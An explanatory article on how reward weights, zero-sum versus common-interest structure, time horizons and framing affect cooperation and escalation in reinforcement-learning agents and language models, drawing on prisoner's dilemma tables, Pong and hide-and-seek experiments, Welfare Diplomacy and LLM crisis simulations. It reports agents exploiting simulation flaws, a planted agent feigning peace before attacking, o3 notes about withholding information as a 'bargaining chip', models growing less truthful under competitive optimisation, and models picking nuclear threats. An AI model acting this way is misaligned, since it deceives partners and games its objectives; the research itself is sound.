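# How rewards, game structure and time horizon shape cooperation and escalation in learned strategies

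## Games, rewards and what counts as cooperation or escalation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. When several such agents act in the same setting, each one's reward depends on what the others do. They may end up helping one another, exploiting one another, or in a growing conflict. The outcome depends a good deal on features the designer chose, such as what each outcome is worth, whose gains count towards the reward, and how long the interaction lasts. Most of the vocabulary for studying this comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other players' decisions. In recent years researchers have also tested large language models on its standard games, with the models picking their moves after reading a description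 of the situation.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two people arrested for the same crime are held separately. Each can stay silent or testify against the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If both testify, each serves four. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves five. Scoring each outcome as five minus the years served gives the table below, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

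| | Column cooperates (silent) | Column defects (testifies) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs, and the prison terms behind them, appear in *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, part of the manual for Axelrod, a software library that recreates the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. The payoffs are conventionally labelled T = 5, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Many authors also require 2R to exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

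If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The column player faces the same payoffs, so two players who follow their own interest get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

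A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a small table, we can find the equilibria by checking each cell. At mutual cooperation, either player gains 2 by switching to defection. Where one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains 1 by switching. At mutual defection, a player who switches loses 1, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but players won't necessarily reach it or like the outcome if they do.

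Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had this doubt. In early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash replied that the result did not apply to the one-shot game, because a hundred linked rounds make a different game.

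Cooperation is an action that gives up some private gain and leaves all players better off if all take it. Defection is taking that gain at the others' expense. In the table, a defector gains 1 or 2 and the other player loses 3 or 4. A social dilemma is any game in which each player gains by defecting but all lose if all defect. These definitions don't depend on motives, so an agent that stays silent out of fear of retaliation cooperates just as much as one that does so out of concern for its partner.

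### Chicken and the stag hunt

Two related games show that cooperation can fail for different reasons. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Hunting the stag and swerving are the cooperative moves. The payoffs below come from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning that also uses the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma.

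| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Lone defector (T) | Lone cooperator (S) | Both defect (P) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 | One defects, the other cooperates |

Neither of the new games has a dominant strategy. In the stag hunt a player should hunt the stag if the other will, and should otherwise go for the hare. Since the hare yields 3 regardless, the stag is the better bet only when the other player hunts it with a probability above two thirds. In chicken a player should do the opposite of the other, going straight if the other is likely to swerve and swerving if not. The threshold with these payoffs is again two thirds, and chicken has a further equilibrium in which each driver swerves with exactly that probability. Nash proved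 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise like this.

*Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of cooperation research, distinguishes two reasons to defect. Greed is a reason when T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, exceeds R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Fear is a reason when P, the payoff for mutual defection, exceeds S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The stag hunt has only fear and chicken has only greed. The prisoner's dilemma has both, which makes cooperation hardest to achieve there. In the stag hunt, a credible assurance that the other player will cooperate removes the only reason to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance slightly strengthens the incentive to defect, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

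(Mu and colleagues apply the label "social dilemma" to all three games, because either greed or fear is enough for them. Under the stricter definition above, only the prisoner's dilemma qualifies.)

### From a table to a learning agent

A payoff table covers a single decision, but most learning experiments use a Markov game, which unfolds over multiple steps. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov game by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, meaning the combination of actions that all the agents take at that step.

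An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Its return is the sum of its rewards over the course of play, usually with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

The smallest useful example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the players' last pair of moves as the state. There are four such pairs, so a policy based only on the previous round needs just five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each pair. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is one such policy. Over ten rounds without discounting, tit-for-tat against a player who always defects earns 0 once and 1 nine times, a return of 9. The defector earns 5 + 9 = 14. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, so the constant defector beats its opponent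 but earns less than half as much as either of them.

In larger Markov games, no single action counts as defection. In Gathering, a widely used test environment that Mu and colleagues describe, two agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they pick up. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from play for a while. Firing earns no reward, but removing the other agent leaves more apples for the shooter. Cooperation in such a game depends on an agent's whole policy and is a matter of degree, since an agent may fire often, rarely, or only when apples run short.

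The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent improves its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán shows that this is exactly right as long as the others keep their policies fixed, and wrong once they are learning too. In chicken, for example, if both learners start by moving at random, swerving averages 4 and going straight averages 3.5, so both drift towards swerving. But once each swerves more than two-thirds of the time, going straight becomes the better move. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem, since defecting earns a higher reward whatever the partner does. In the stag hunt, the partner's early behaviour can decide the outcome. Against a random partner, hunting stag averages 2.5 and hunting hare averages 3, so beginners tend towards the hare.

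*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play needs no human opponents, and the opposition improves along with the learner. However, an agent's return against a particular partner depends on both players' policies. In one of Garrido-Merchán's worked examples, two fixed policies give one player a return of 6.7, but that player could guarantee at most 4.7 against a capable opponent, and the difference comes entirely from the opponent's mistakes.

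### What the game pays and what the agent maximises

So far "payoff" and "reward" have meant nearly the same thing, and in many experiments they are the same, but they can differ. A game payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player under the rules, such as years in prison, apples or territory. A reward function gives the number that the designer trains the agent to maximise. The designer can use the game's payoffs as rewards or choose something else.

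A common change is to let an agent's reward count the other player's payoff as well:

reward = own payoff + *w* × other's payoff

The weight *w* runs from −1 to +1. At *w* = −1, the agent counts the other player's loss as an equal gain of its own, which is pure rivalry. At *w* = 0, it counts only its own payoff, which is self-interest. At *w* = +1, it counts both payoffs equally, so two agents with this weight maximise the same sum.

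The idea comes from social psychology, where "social value orientation" is the name for how much a person cares about others' outcomes relative to their own. Researchers have built it into learning agents in several forms. The formula in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) has two weights, one on the agent's own reward and one on the other's; fixing the weight on one's own at 1 gives the version above. For groups, the "effective reward" in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) draws on the average reward of everyone else. The agents in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) work differently. Each has a target for how rewards should divide between itself and the group, and an extra term in what it maximises depends on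 how far the actual division lies from that target. (The letter *w* in that paper stands for the strength of this extra term, so its values do not carry over.)

Changing *w* does not change the game's payoffs. A lone cooperator still serves five years, whatever reward the training procedure assigns to that outcome. Cooperation is therefore best judged by payoffs, because an agent with a high *w* may give up payoff without giving up any reward.

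### Escalation

Escalation is raising the level of harm or the stakes in a conflict to gain advantage or avoid loss. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study, adds that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. The study also covers two kinds of unintended escalation. A side may take a step that it considers routine but its enemy does not, or a pilot may bomb the wrong target. An observer who sees only the moves, and not the reasons for them, often cannot tell these cases from deliberate escalation.

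Strategists picture the possible steps as a ladder. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a simulated nuclear crisis in which language models play the leaders of two rival states, choosing each turn from a ladder of 30 options. Payne adapted it from a 44-rung version by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. A shortened version looks like this:

| Level | Option | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
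| 0 | Return to start line | Forces go back to pre-crisis positions |
| 20 | Economic pressure | Limited sanctions, frozen assets |
| 50 | Limited military probing | Border incursions, reconnaissance flights |
| 80 | Major conventional operations | Full-scale assault |
| 350 | Nuclear threat | Aim at the opponent's forces and demand withdrawal |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | Tactical strike on a military target |
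| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attack on the capital and population centres |

The models receive only the verbal descriptions, and the numbers are used only for scoring. Other ladders are coarser. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has five grades, which run from not escalating at all, through threatening and then using conventional force, to threatening and then using nuclear weapons.

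Escalation partly overlaps with defection, and in Payne's simulation it creates something close to a social dilemma. Territory moves towards the side that acted at the higher level of escalation, in proportion to the gap, so each side has a reason to go one step above the other. If both escalate equally, neither gains territory and the war is more destructive for both.

Escalation differs from defection in the prisoner's dilemma, however, in ways that affect what an experiment can measure. Defection is all or nothing, while escalation has levels, so a count of escalations is not very informative without the levels reached. A single round of the dilemma also gives a player nothing to react to, whereas *Dangerous Thresholds* describes escalation as frequently reciprocal, with each side trying harder to win or to avoid losing. Payne's players move simultaneously within a turn but see all earlier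 turns, so one player can escalate in response to the other's previous escalation.

Defection and escalation also differ in what players can lose. Whatever the other player does, a player scores more by defecting than by cooperating, and the worst joint outcome still gives each player 1. Escalation can leave both sides with less than they started with. Payne ties losses to the average of the two sides' escalation levels, so even a side that escalates alone wears down its own forces. Conventional forces shrink by about 23% a turn when both sides are at level 450, and by 70% when both are at 1000. Escalation also doesn't require a cooperative arrangement to betray. Two states fighting over territory that only one can hold, where every gain is the other's loss, can still choose between sanctions and missiles.

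### Three ways to give an agent an objective

An experimenter who wants an agent to pursue something can reward it in training, state the payoffs in a prompt, or state a goal in a prompt.

Reward in training works by changing the agent. Suppose a learner in a single-round prisoner's dilemma estimates that defecting is worth 2. It defects, its partner cooperates, and it receives 5. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, would then raise the estimate to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 at a learning rate of 0.1. This makes the learner a little more inclined to defect. The learner doesn't need a description of the game, and the change persists after the round.

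When a researcher writes the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoff table into a prompt and asks a language model for a move, the model may reason carefully about the numbers, but it never receives the points and its weights don't change.

A goal stated in a prompt is even less precise. In one of Payne's scenarios, each model's prompt states that the side with more territory after 15 turns wins an entire mining concession and the loser gets nothing. This defines winning but assigns no numerical value to a ruined army or a destroyed city, so the model has to supply those values from its training. Some tests specify even less and leave the model to decide what matters. In an example from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the prompt describes conventional strikes by China that have halved the prewar US nuclear arsenal, mentions that some advisers favour a high-yield nuclear strike, and offers the five grades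 of response. Google's Gemini chose the nuclear threat, on the grounds that it would draw a firm line without starting a nuclear war.

Only training changes the policy. A prompt is part of what the agent observes, and the same policy can act very differently on different observations. So evidence about one route does not settle the others. If a language model defects after reading the payoff table, that does not show that training on those payoffs would produce a defector, because the model may be repeating discussions of a famous puzzle from its training text. Similarly, small agents that learn to defect from reward are weak evidence of what a language model will do when someone describes the same game to it.

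In practice the routes also mix. Every language model in these experiments had already been trained, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of the model's answers shape the reward. Payne found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in crises without a deadline and far more aggressive in crises with one, and attributed the restraint to this earlier training. That is plausible, but Payne compared finished models from different companies, which differ in many other ways. A direct test would be to train one model under two different rewards and give both versions the same crisis.

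## Zero-sum, common-interest and mixed-motive rewards

Agents can gain from cooperating only if some outcomes are better than others for all of them. Whether such outcomes exist depends on how the agents' rewards are related, and game theorists use this relationship to divide games into three classes.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero for every combination of actions, so one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Games whose rewards add up to some other fixed total work the same way. Chess scored as 1, 0 and ½ has a total of 1 but the same best moves, because halving every reward and adding ½ doesn't change which action is best. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward for every combination of actions. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs are close to this, since either both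 succeed or neither does.

All other games are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, the players' combined payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does.

Players in a two-player zero-sum game can't both gain by cooperating, because an outcome better for both would have a higher total payoff, and the total is fixed. Choosing between outcomes at random doesn't change this, since the average total stays the same. Repeating the game doesn't either, because rounds that each add up to zero also add up to zero overall, even with discounting if both players use the same discount factor. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can promise to keep cooperating and threaten to stop because mutual cooperation gives each player 2 more per round than mutual defection,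 a surplus that doesn't exist in a repeated zero-sum game.

This argument applies only to two players. With three or more, some players can still gain together at the expense of the rest when the total is fixed, so alliances can make sense even though no outcome is better for everyone.

### Rewarding the lead over the other player

A weight of *w* = −1 makes any two-player game zero-sum. Each player's reward is then its own payoff minus the other's, and the two rewards cancel out. (A weight of +1 makes any game common-interest.) Applied to the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, *w* = −1 gives these rewards:

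| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both worth 0. Defecting also gains a player more than before: 5 whatever the other player does, compared with 2 or 1 under the original payoffs, depending on the other player's choice. Two agents that both defect still serve four years each, rather than the two they would serve if both cooperated, but their rewards no longer reflect the difference.

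For weights *w* between −1 and 0, the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection is 2(1 + *w*). It is 2 for a self-interested player (*w* = 0), 1 at *w* = −0.5 and 0 at *w* = −1. As this advantage shrinks, players need more patience to sustain cooperation in a repeated game.

The choice of reward can reverse which strategy looks best. Over ten rounds, the constant defector beats tit-for-tat by 14 to 9, while two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. The defector does better than those players if the reward is the lead over the opponent (+5 against 0), but worse if the reward is the player's own payoff (14 against 30).

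Rewarding players for winning has the same effect as setting *w* = −1 explicitly. Suppose the player with more points receives 1, the other receives 0, and a tie gives each ½. The rewards add up to 1 however many points the players score, so a 30–30 tie is worth no more than a 10–10 tie. Similarly, the ranks in a field of ten always add up to 55, so one player can move up only if another moves down. A tournament with a fixed prize pool is also constant-sum, as is Payne's mining-concession scenario, where the side with more territory takes everything.

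Whether cooperation improves a player's rank depends on whom the player is competing against. Axelrod ranked strategies by their total points against many partners, and tit-for-tat did well without ever outscoring a partner in a single match. Two players who cooperate in a large field both move up relative to everyone else, but they can't both move up if the ranking covers only the two of them.

### Pong with nine different rewards

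An early experiment varied the reward in steps between zero-sum and common-interest. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to play Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the raw screen image. The agents learned independently and did not communicate.

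An agent that lost the ball always received −1. Only the reward for scoring varied, from +1 to −1. At +1 the game is ordinary zero-sum Pong. At −1 both agents lose a point whenever either misses, so their interests are identical. The values in between are mixed-motive. Each scoring reward corresponds exactly to a value of the weight *w*. If we take the underlying payoff to be −1 for losing the ball and 0 otherwise, the scorer's reward is 0 + *w* × (−1), or −*w*. A scoring reward of +1 therefore means *w* = −1, and −1 means *w* = +1.

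Each pair trained for 50 periods of 250,000 time steps and then played ten test games. The figures below are averages with their spread:

| Reward for scoring | Paddle-bounces per point | Wall-bounces per paddle-bounce | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (zero-sum) | 7.2 ± 1.0 | 0.87 | 114 ± 40 |
| +0.75 | 7.6 ± 0.7 | 0.83 | 129 ± 39 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 ± 0.5 | 0.64 | 148 ± 41 |
| +0.25 | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 1.11 | 276 ± 39 |
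| 0 | 4.3 ± 0.3 | 0.78 | 408 ± 101 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 ± 0.4 | 0.60 | 449 ± 100 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 ± 0.2 | 0.38 | 433 ± 99 |
| −0.75 | 410 ± 535 | 0.02 | 592 ± 302 |
| −1 (common-interest) | 655 ± 543 | 0.01 | 393 ± 139 |

The zero-sum agents became competent rivals who served quickly and often bounced the ball off the walls. The common-interest agents passed the ball straight across the screen. In some rallies, both agents moved to the top edge of the screen and kept the ball going almost indefinitely. The edge made this easier because a random movement could take the paddle in only one direction. The agents didn't always find this strategy, which explains the very large spread in the results.

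Rallies got shorter as the reward for scoring fell to 0, then longer as it became negative. Rally length is therefore a poor measure of cooperation on its own. Seven bounces between rivals come from two skilled players trying to beat each other, while six bounces at a scoring reward of −0.5 come from players that both do better when the ball stays in play. Very long rallies appeared only at −0.75 and −1, and the change was abrupt.

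In Pong, the agent that has just scored must press "fire" to restart play. At scoring rewards of 0 and below, the agents stopped doing so, which the designers hadn't asked for. They could only lose points by playing, and they lost none by leaving the ball unserved. The game restarted only because the test settings made agents choose a random action 1% of the time. "Fire" is one of four actions, so a random serve should come about once every 400 frames, which is close to the measured serving times. At −1, rallying endlessly and waiting endlessly avoid losing points equally well, and the agents learned some of both.

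Tampuu and colleagues also noticed that both zero-sum agents' networks predicted rewards near 0.5 in most situations, although the realistic expectation for equally skilled players is 0. Overestimation is a known bias of Q-learning. The researchers thought that more accurate estimates might have produced cooperation at less extreme rewards, so the reward at which behaviour changed probably depends on the learning method as well as the game.

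### The same weights in a negotiation

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) ran a similar comparison with a language model in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each knows only its own values for the items. They exchange messages and then submit private proposals. If the proposals don't match, both score zero. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on this game with *w* at −1, 0 and +1. In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues that earned above-average rewards.

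Training worked well for the self-interested and common-interest versions. In the self-interested version (*w* = 0), the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 with human partners. In the common-interest version (*w* = +1), where the score counts both players' points, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in self-play and from 4.6 to 11.6 with human partners. Most of the improvement came from reaching valid agreements more often, not from better bargaining. At *w* = 0, the model also became more honest and consistent. The share of messages that misstated values, proposed something impossible or contradicted the agreement fell from 27% to 6%.

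At *w* = −1, the copies learned to agree with each other, but the model did not improve against GPT-4. In preliminary games with humans, the model failed to reach an agreement about 95% of the time.

Liao and colleagues found that this happened because the model had learned to submit the items that the *other* player should receive, not because it had learned to be hostile. Two copies of the model that both do this make matching proposals, but the model's proposals don't match those of a human partner who follows the rules. Few zero-sum games ended in agreement early in training, so the model had few useful examples and learned a bad convention from them.

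The players also have little reason to agree in this version. If they make no deal, both get 0. Any deal that puts one player ahead puts the other behind by the same amount, so the player who expects to be behind does better by preventing it. An even deal is the only kind both would accept, and it's worth no more to them than making no deal.

### An arms race between teams

The Pong agents settled into stable behaviour, but opposed rewards can also keep both sides changing for a long time. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Every seeker received the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching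 objects, and the only other incentive was a penalty for straying too far from the play area.

The agents trained by self-play and went through six stages:

| Approximate training | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million episodes | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb over the walls |
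| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
| Afterwards | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Each new strategy made the opponents' old one inadequate, giving them an incentive to find another. This resembles an arms race, but it wasn't escalation in the sense of growing harm. Only the sophistication of the strategies increased, while the hiders' penalty for being seen was the same in the last stage as in the first.

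The same game also produced cooperation, because its reward was zero-sum between teams but common-interest within each team. Hiders carried separate boxes to the building site. During preparation, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the final stage, but competition also led the agents to exploit flaws in the simulation. Box-riding worked only because agents could push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. The team also reports that hiders in some cases ran out of the area, using boxes as shields.

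### Making disarmament pay

Changing the rules of a zero-sum game can give all the players a reason to cooperate. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers negotiate, form alliances and fight over territories called supply centres. The first to hold 18 centres wins. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) points out that in the standard game, no outcome is better for all seven players than any other. Players often help one another, but always at someone else's expense, and only one can win unless a group agrees to a draw.

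Their variant changes three rules. Each player earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years. Players try to collect as many points as possible, and there is no winner. A player with five centres and two units earns three points that year. Disbanding both units would raise this to five but leave the centres undefended.

The researchers proved that universal disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium on a simplified board with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre, waits until an agreed year and then disbands everything. If anyone breaks the agreement, the others seize that player's centres. Earlier disarmament is better for everyone. The agreement fails to be an equilibrium only if the agreed date is two years before the end, when a player can rearm and take undefended centres before the others have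 time to retaliate.

The researchers then prompted language models to play both versions without further training. The models captured far fewer centres from one another in Welfare Diplomacy. The new incentives should produce this drop, but the prompts changed along with the rules, so some of the effect may come from how they described the game. GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare of the models tested, and many of the others did no better than random play.

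This peace was easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues built an agent that behaved like the others until they had disarmed or three years had passed. It then switched to a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the standard game, conquered their centres, and disarmed again to collect points. A single such agent profited at the others' expense. The language models kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had begun attacking. The new rules made cooperation worthwhile, but the equilibrium also depends on punishing defectors, which the models didn't do.

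### Does competitive training carry over to other games?

If zero-sum rewards remove the reason to cooperate, a model trained on them might also become less cooperative elsewhere. The evidence on this is limited. In the most relevant experiment, reported in *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by self-play on different sets of games. These included two zero-sum games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker). They also included Mini Hanabi, a small version of a card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own, and all share one score.

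The researchers tested the resulting models on Mini Hanabi and a harder version, Simple Hanabi. They also had copies of the models work together on mathematics and science questions in AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together.

| Training games | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | AutoGen average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe only | 50.5 | 29.8 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker only | 45.0 | 29.4 | 81.5 |
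| Both zero-sum games | 24.5 | 11.5 | 80.3 |
| Mini Hanabi only | 55.6 | 33.9 | 81.5 |
| All three | 54.3 | 36.8 | 82.2 |

Yuan and colleagues emphasise the gap between the model trained on both zero-sum games and the model trained on all three games, and conclude that cooperative games are necessary for cooperative skills to carry over. The other rows make this conclusion less convincing. The model trained only on tic-tac-toe came close to the Mini Hanabi specialist at Mini Hanabi, and the poker specialist tied with the Mini Hanabi specialist in AutoGen. Even the model trained on both zero-sum games did slightly better in AutoGen than the untrained model, which averaged 79.1. These results don't show that competitive training damages teamwork in general.

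Hanabi tests measure skill at cooperating, not willingness to cooperate, because teammates share a score and no one is tempted to defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on 38 games. The models behaved much alike in competitive and coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes such differences to training, but a comparison of finished models cannot show whether competitive self-play contributed. To test that, researchers would have to train a model on zero-sum games and then give it a social dilemma, using an otherwise identical model without that training as a control.

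Competition can also affect people outside the game. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over audiences in competitive settings such as selling and election campaigns. The models developed misaligned behaviour even when explicitly told to stay truthful. This is evidence that models can become less honest as they get better at competing, but it doesn't show whether the same models would betray a partner in a prisoner's dilemma.

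### Is a common interest enough?

Players in a common-interest game can miss the best outcome even though they all want the same thing. The best outcome is always an equilibrium, because no player can improve on it by switching, but worse equilibria may also exist. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 3 and 1, suppose that each hunter's reward is the sum of both payoffs. Two stag hunters then receive 8 each, two hare hunters receive 6 each, and a mismatched pair receives 4 each. If both are hunting hare, either one who switches alone drops from 6 to 4, so both can remain stuck hunting hare.

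Agents therefore also have to coordinate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of one language model could do this without communicating, when each knew it was playing a copy of itself. In two-player games, the copies mostly did better than the Nash equilibrium benchmark, especially when they needed to choose matching actions. In team games with three actions, most models did worse than that benchmark.

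*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed nearly all of these difficulties. Ten copies of the same model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents could see who held what, and request and send as much information as they liked. Sending was free, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent's prompt included instructions to maximise the system's total revenue and to cooperate. A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted finished tasks immediately completed 204 tasks, which served as the practical maximum.

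To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software sent all the requests, the models still had to decide whether to answer. When software answered all the requests, the models only had to ask and submit. The table gives the number of completed tasks as a percentage of the maximum for eight models released in 2025:

| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
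|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, performed almost perfectly when others' help was guaranteed but poorly when it had to provide help itself.

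About 39% of o3's private notes explicitly mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one described an item as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such notes. Since sending information helps others at no loss to the sender, an agent with a positive *w* should send it, and an agent with *w* = 0 should be indifferent. Deliberate withholding implies either a negative *w* or a belief that the information can be traded for something. The bargaining language fits the second explanation better, although written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acts.

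The evidence of deliberate withholding is weaker for o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues class it with o3 as a model that fails to cooperate, but only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes mentioned withholding or leverage. Its output also fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum when software took over the requests, though better requests gave it no new reason to withhold. The software contacted every listed holder of every missing piece each round, and o3-mini may have struggled with the volume of messages.

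The agents' only common interest was the one a prompt told them to pursue. Each agent's revenue depended on the tasks it submitted, and none had been trained with the group's revenue as a reward. The researchers called this mismatch the "instruction-utility gap" and tried to narrow it by paying the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared. The bonus almost tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best procedure in the prompt raised o3's output to 63 tasks and doubled GPT-5-mini's.

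In a third variation, agents could no longer see one another's revenue, in case the comparison was making them competitive. Output rose by 49% for GPT-5-mini and 22% for o3, but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. The change also removed public system messages and the agents' memory of their own earlier notes, so the gains might not come from reduced rivalry.

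## The same payoffs under different descriptions

People play a prisoner's dilemma differently depending on what the experimenter calls it. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American college students play the same dilemma over several rounds as either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". About a third cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two thirds in the Community Game. The name also had a strong effect in a second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Other people who were asked to predict the players' moves greatly underestimated this effect, and a player's reputation did not predict whether that player would cooperate.

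The two groups of students faced the same structure, meaning the available actions, the number of rounds and each player's payoff from each outcome. Only the framing, or how the game is described to the players, differed. A reminder to think long-term is also framing, but a deadline changes the structure because it limits how long play can last. Framing affects other games too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024), a review of such effects, describes an experiment in which people turned down low offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff".

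A small reinforcement learner learns the same thing whether its designer calls the actions "cooperate" and "defect" or 0 and 1, but a language model playing from a prompt learns about the game only through words. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari therefore distinguished in 2023 between a model's ability to work out a good strategy from a game's structure and its response to context, such as whether the other player is a friend or a foreign government.

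### Taking the words away

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports a test similar to the Wall Street experiment, using the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds, with prompts that included the payoff table and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. When the researchers asked only for a move, with no reasoning, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of every run. The much smaller Llama-3-8B defected almost every time.

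The researchers then changed the prompt step by step. The three larger models kept cooperating without the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", without the statement about the equilibrium, and with rescaled payoffs. The name of the game therefore made no difference to these models, although it had mattered a lot to the students. The models stopped cooperating reliably when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

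Removing those words did not make the models good strategists. On 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of games and Llama-3-70B in none. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a clearer effect, shifting Llama-3-70B from always cooperating to almost always defecting when the payoffs and labels were unchanged.

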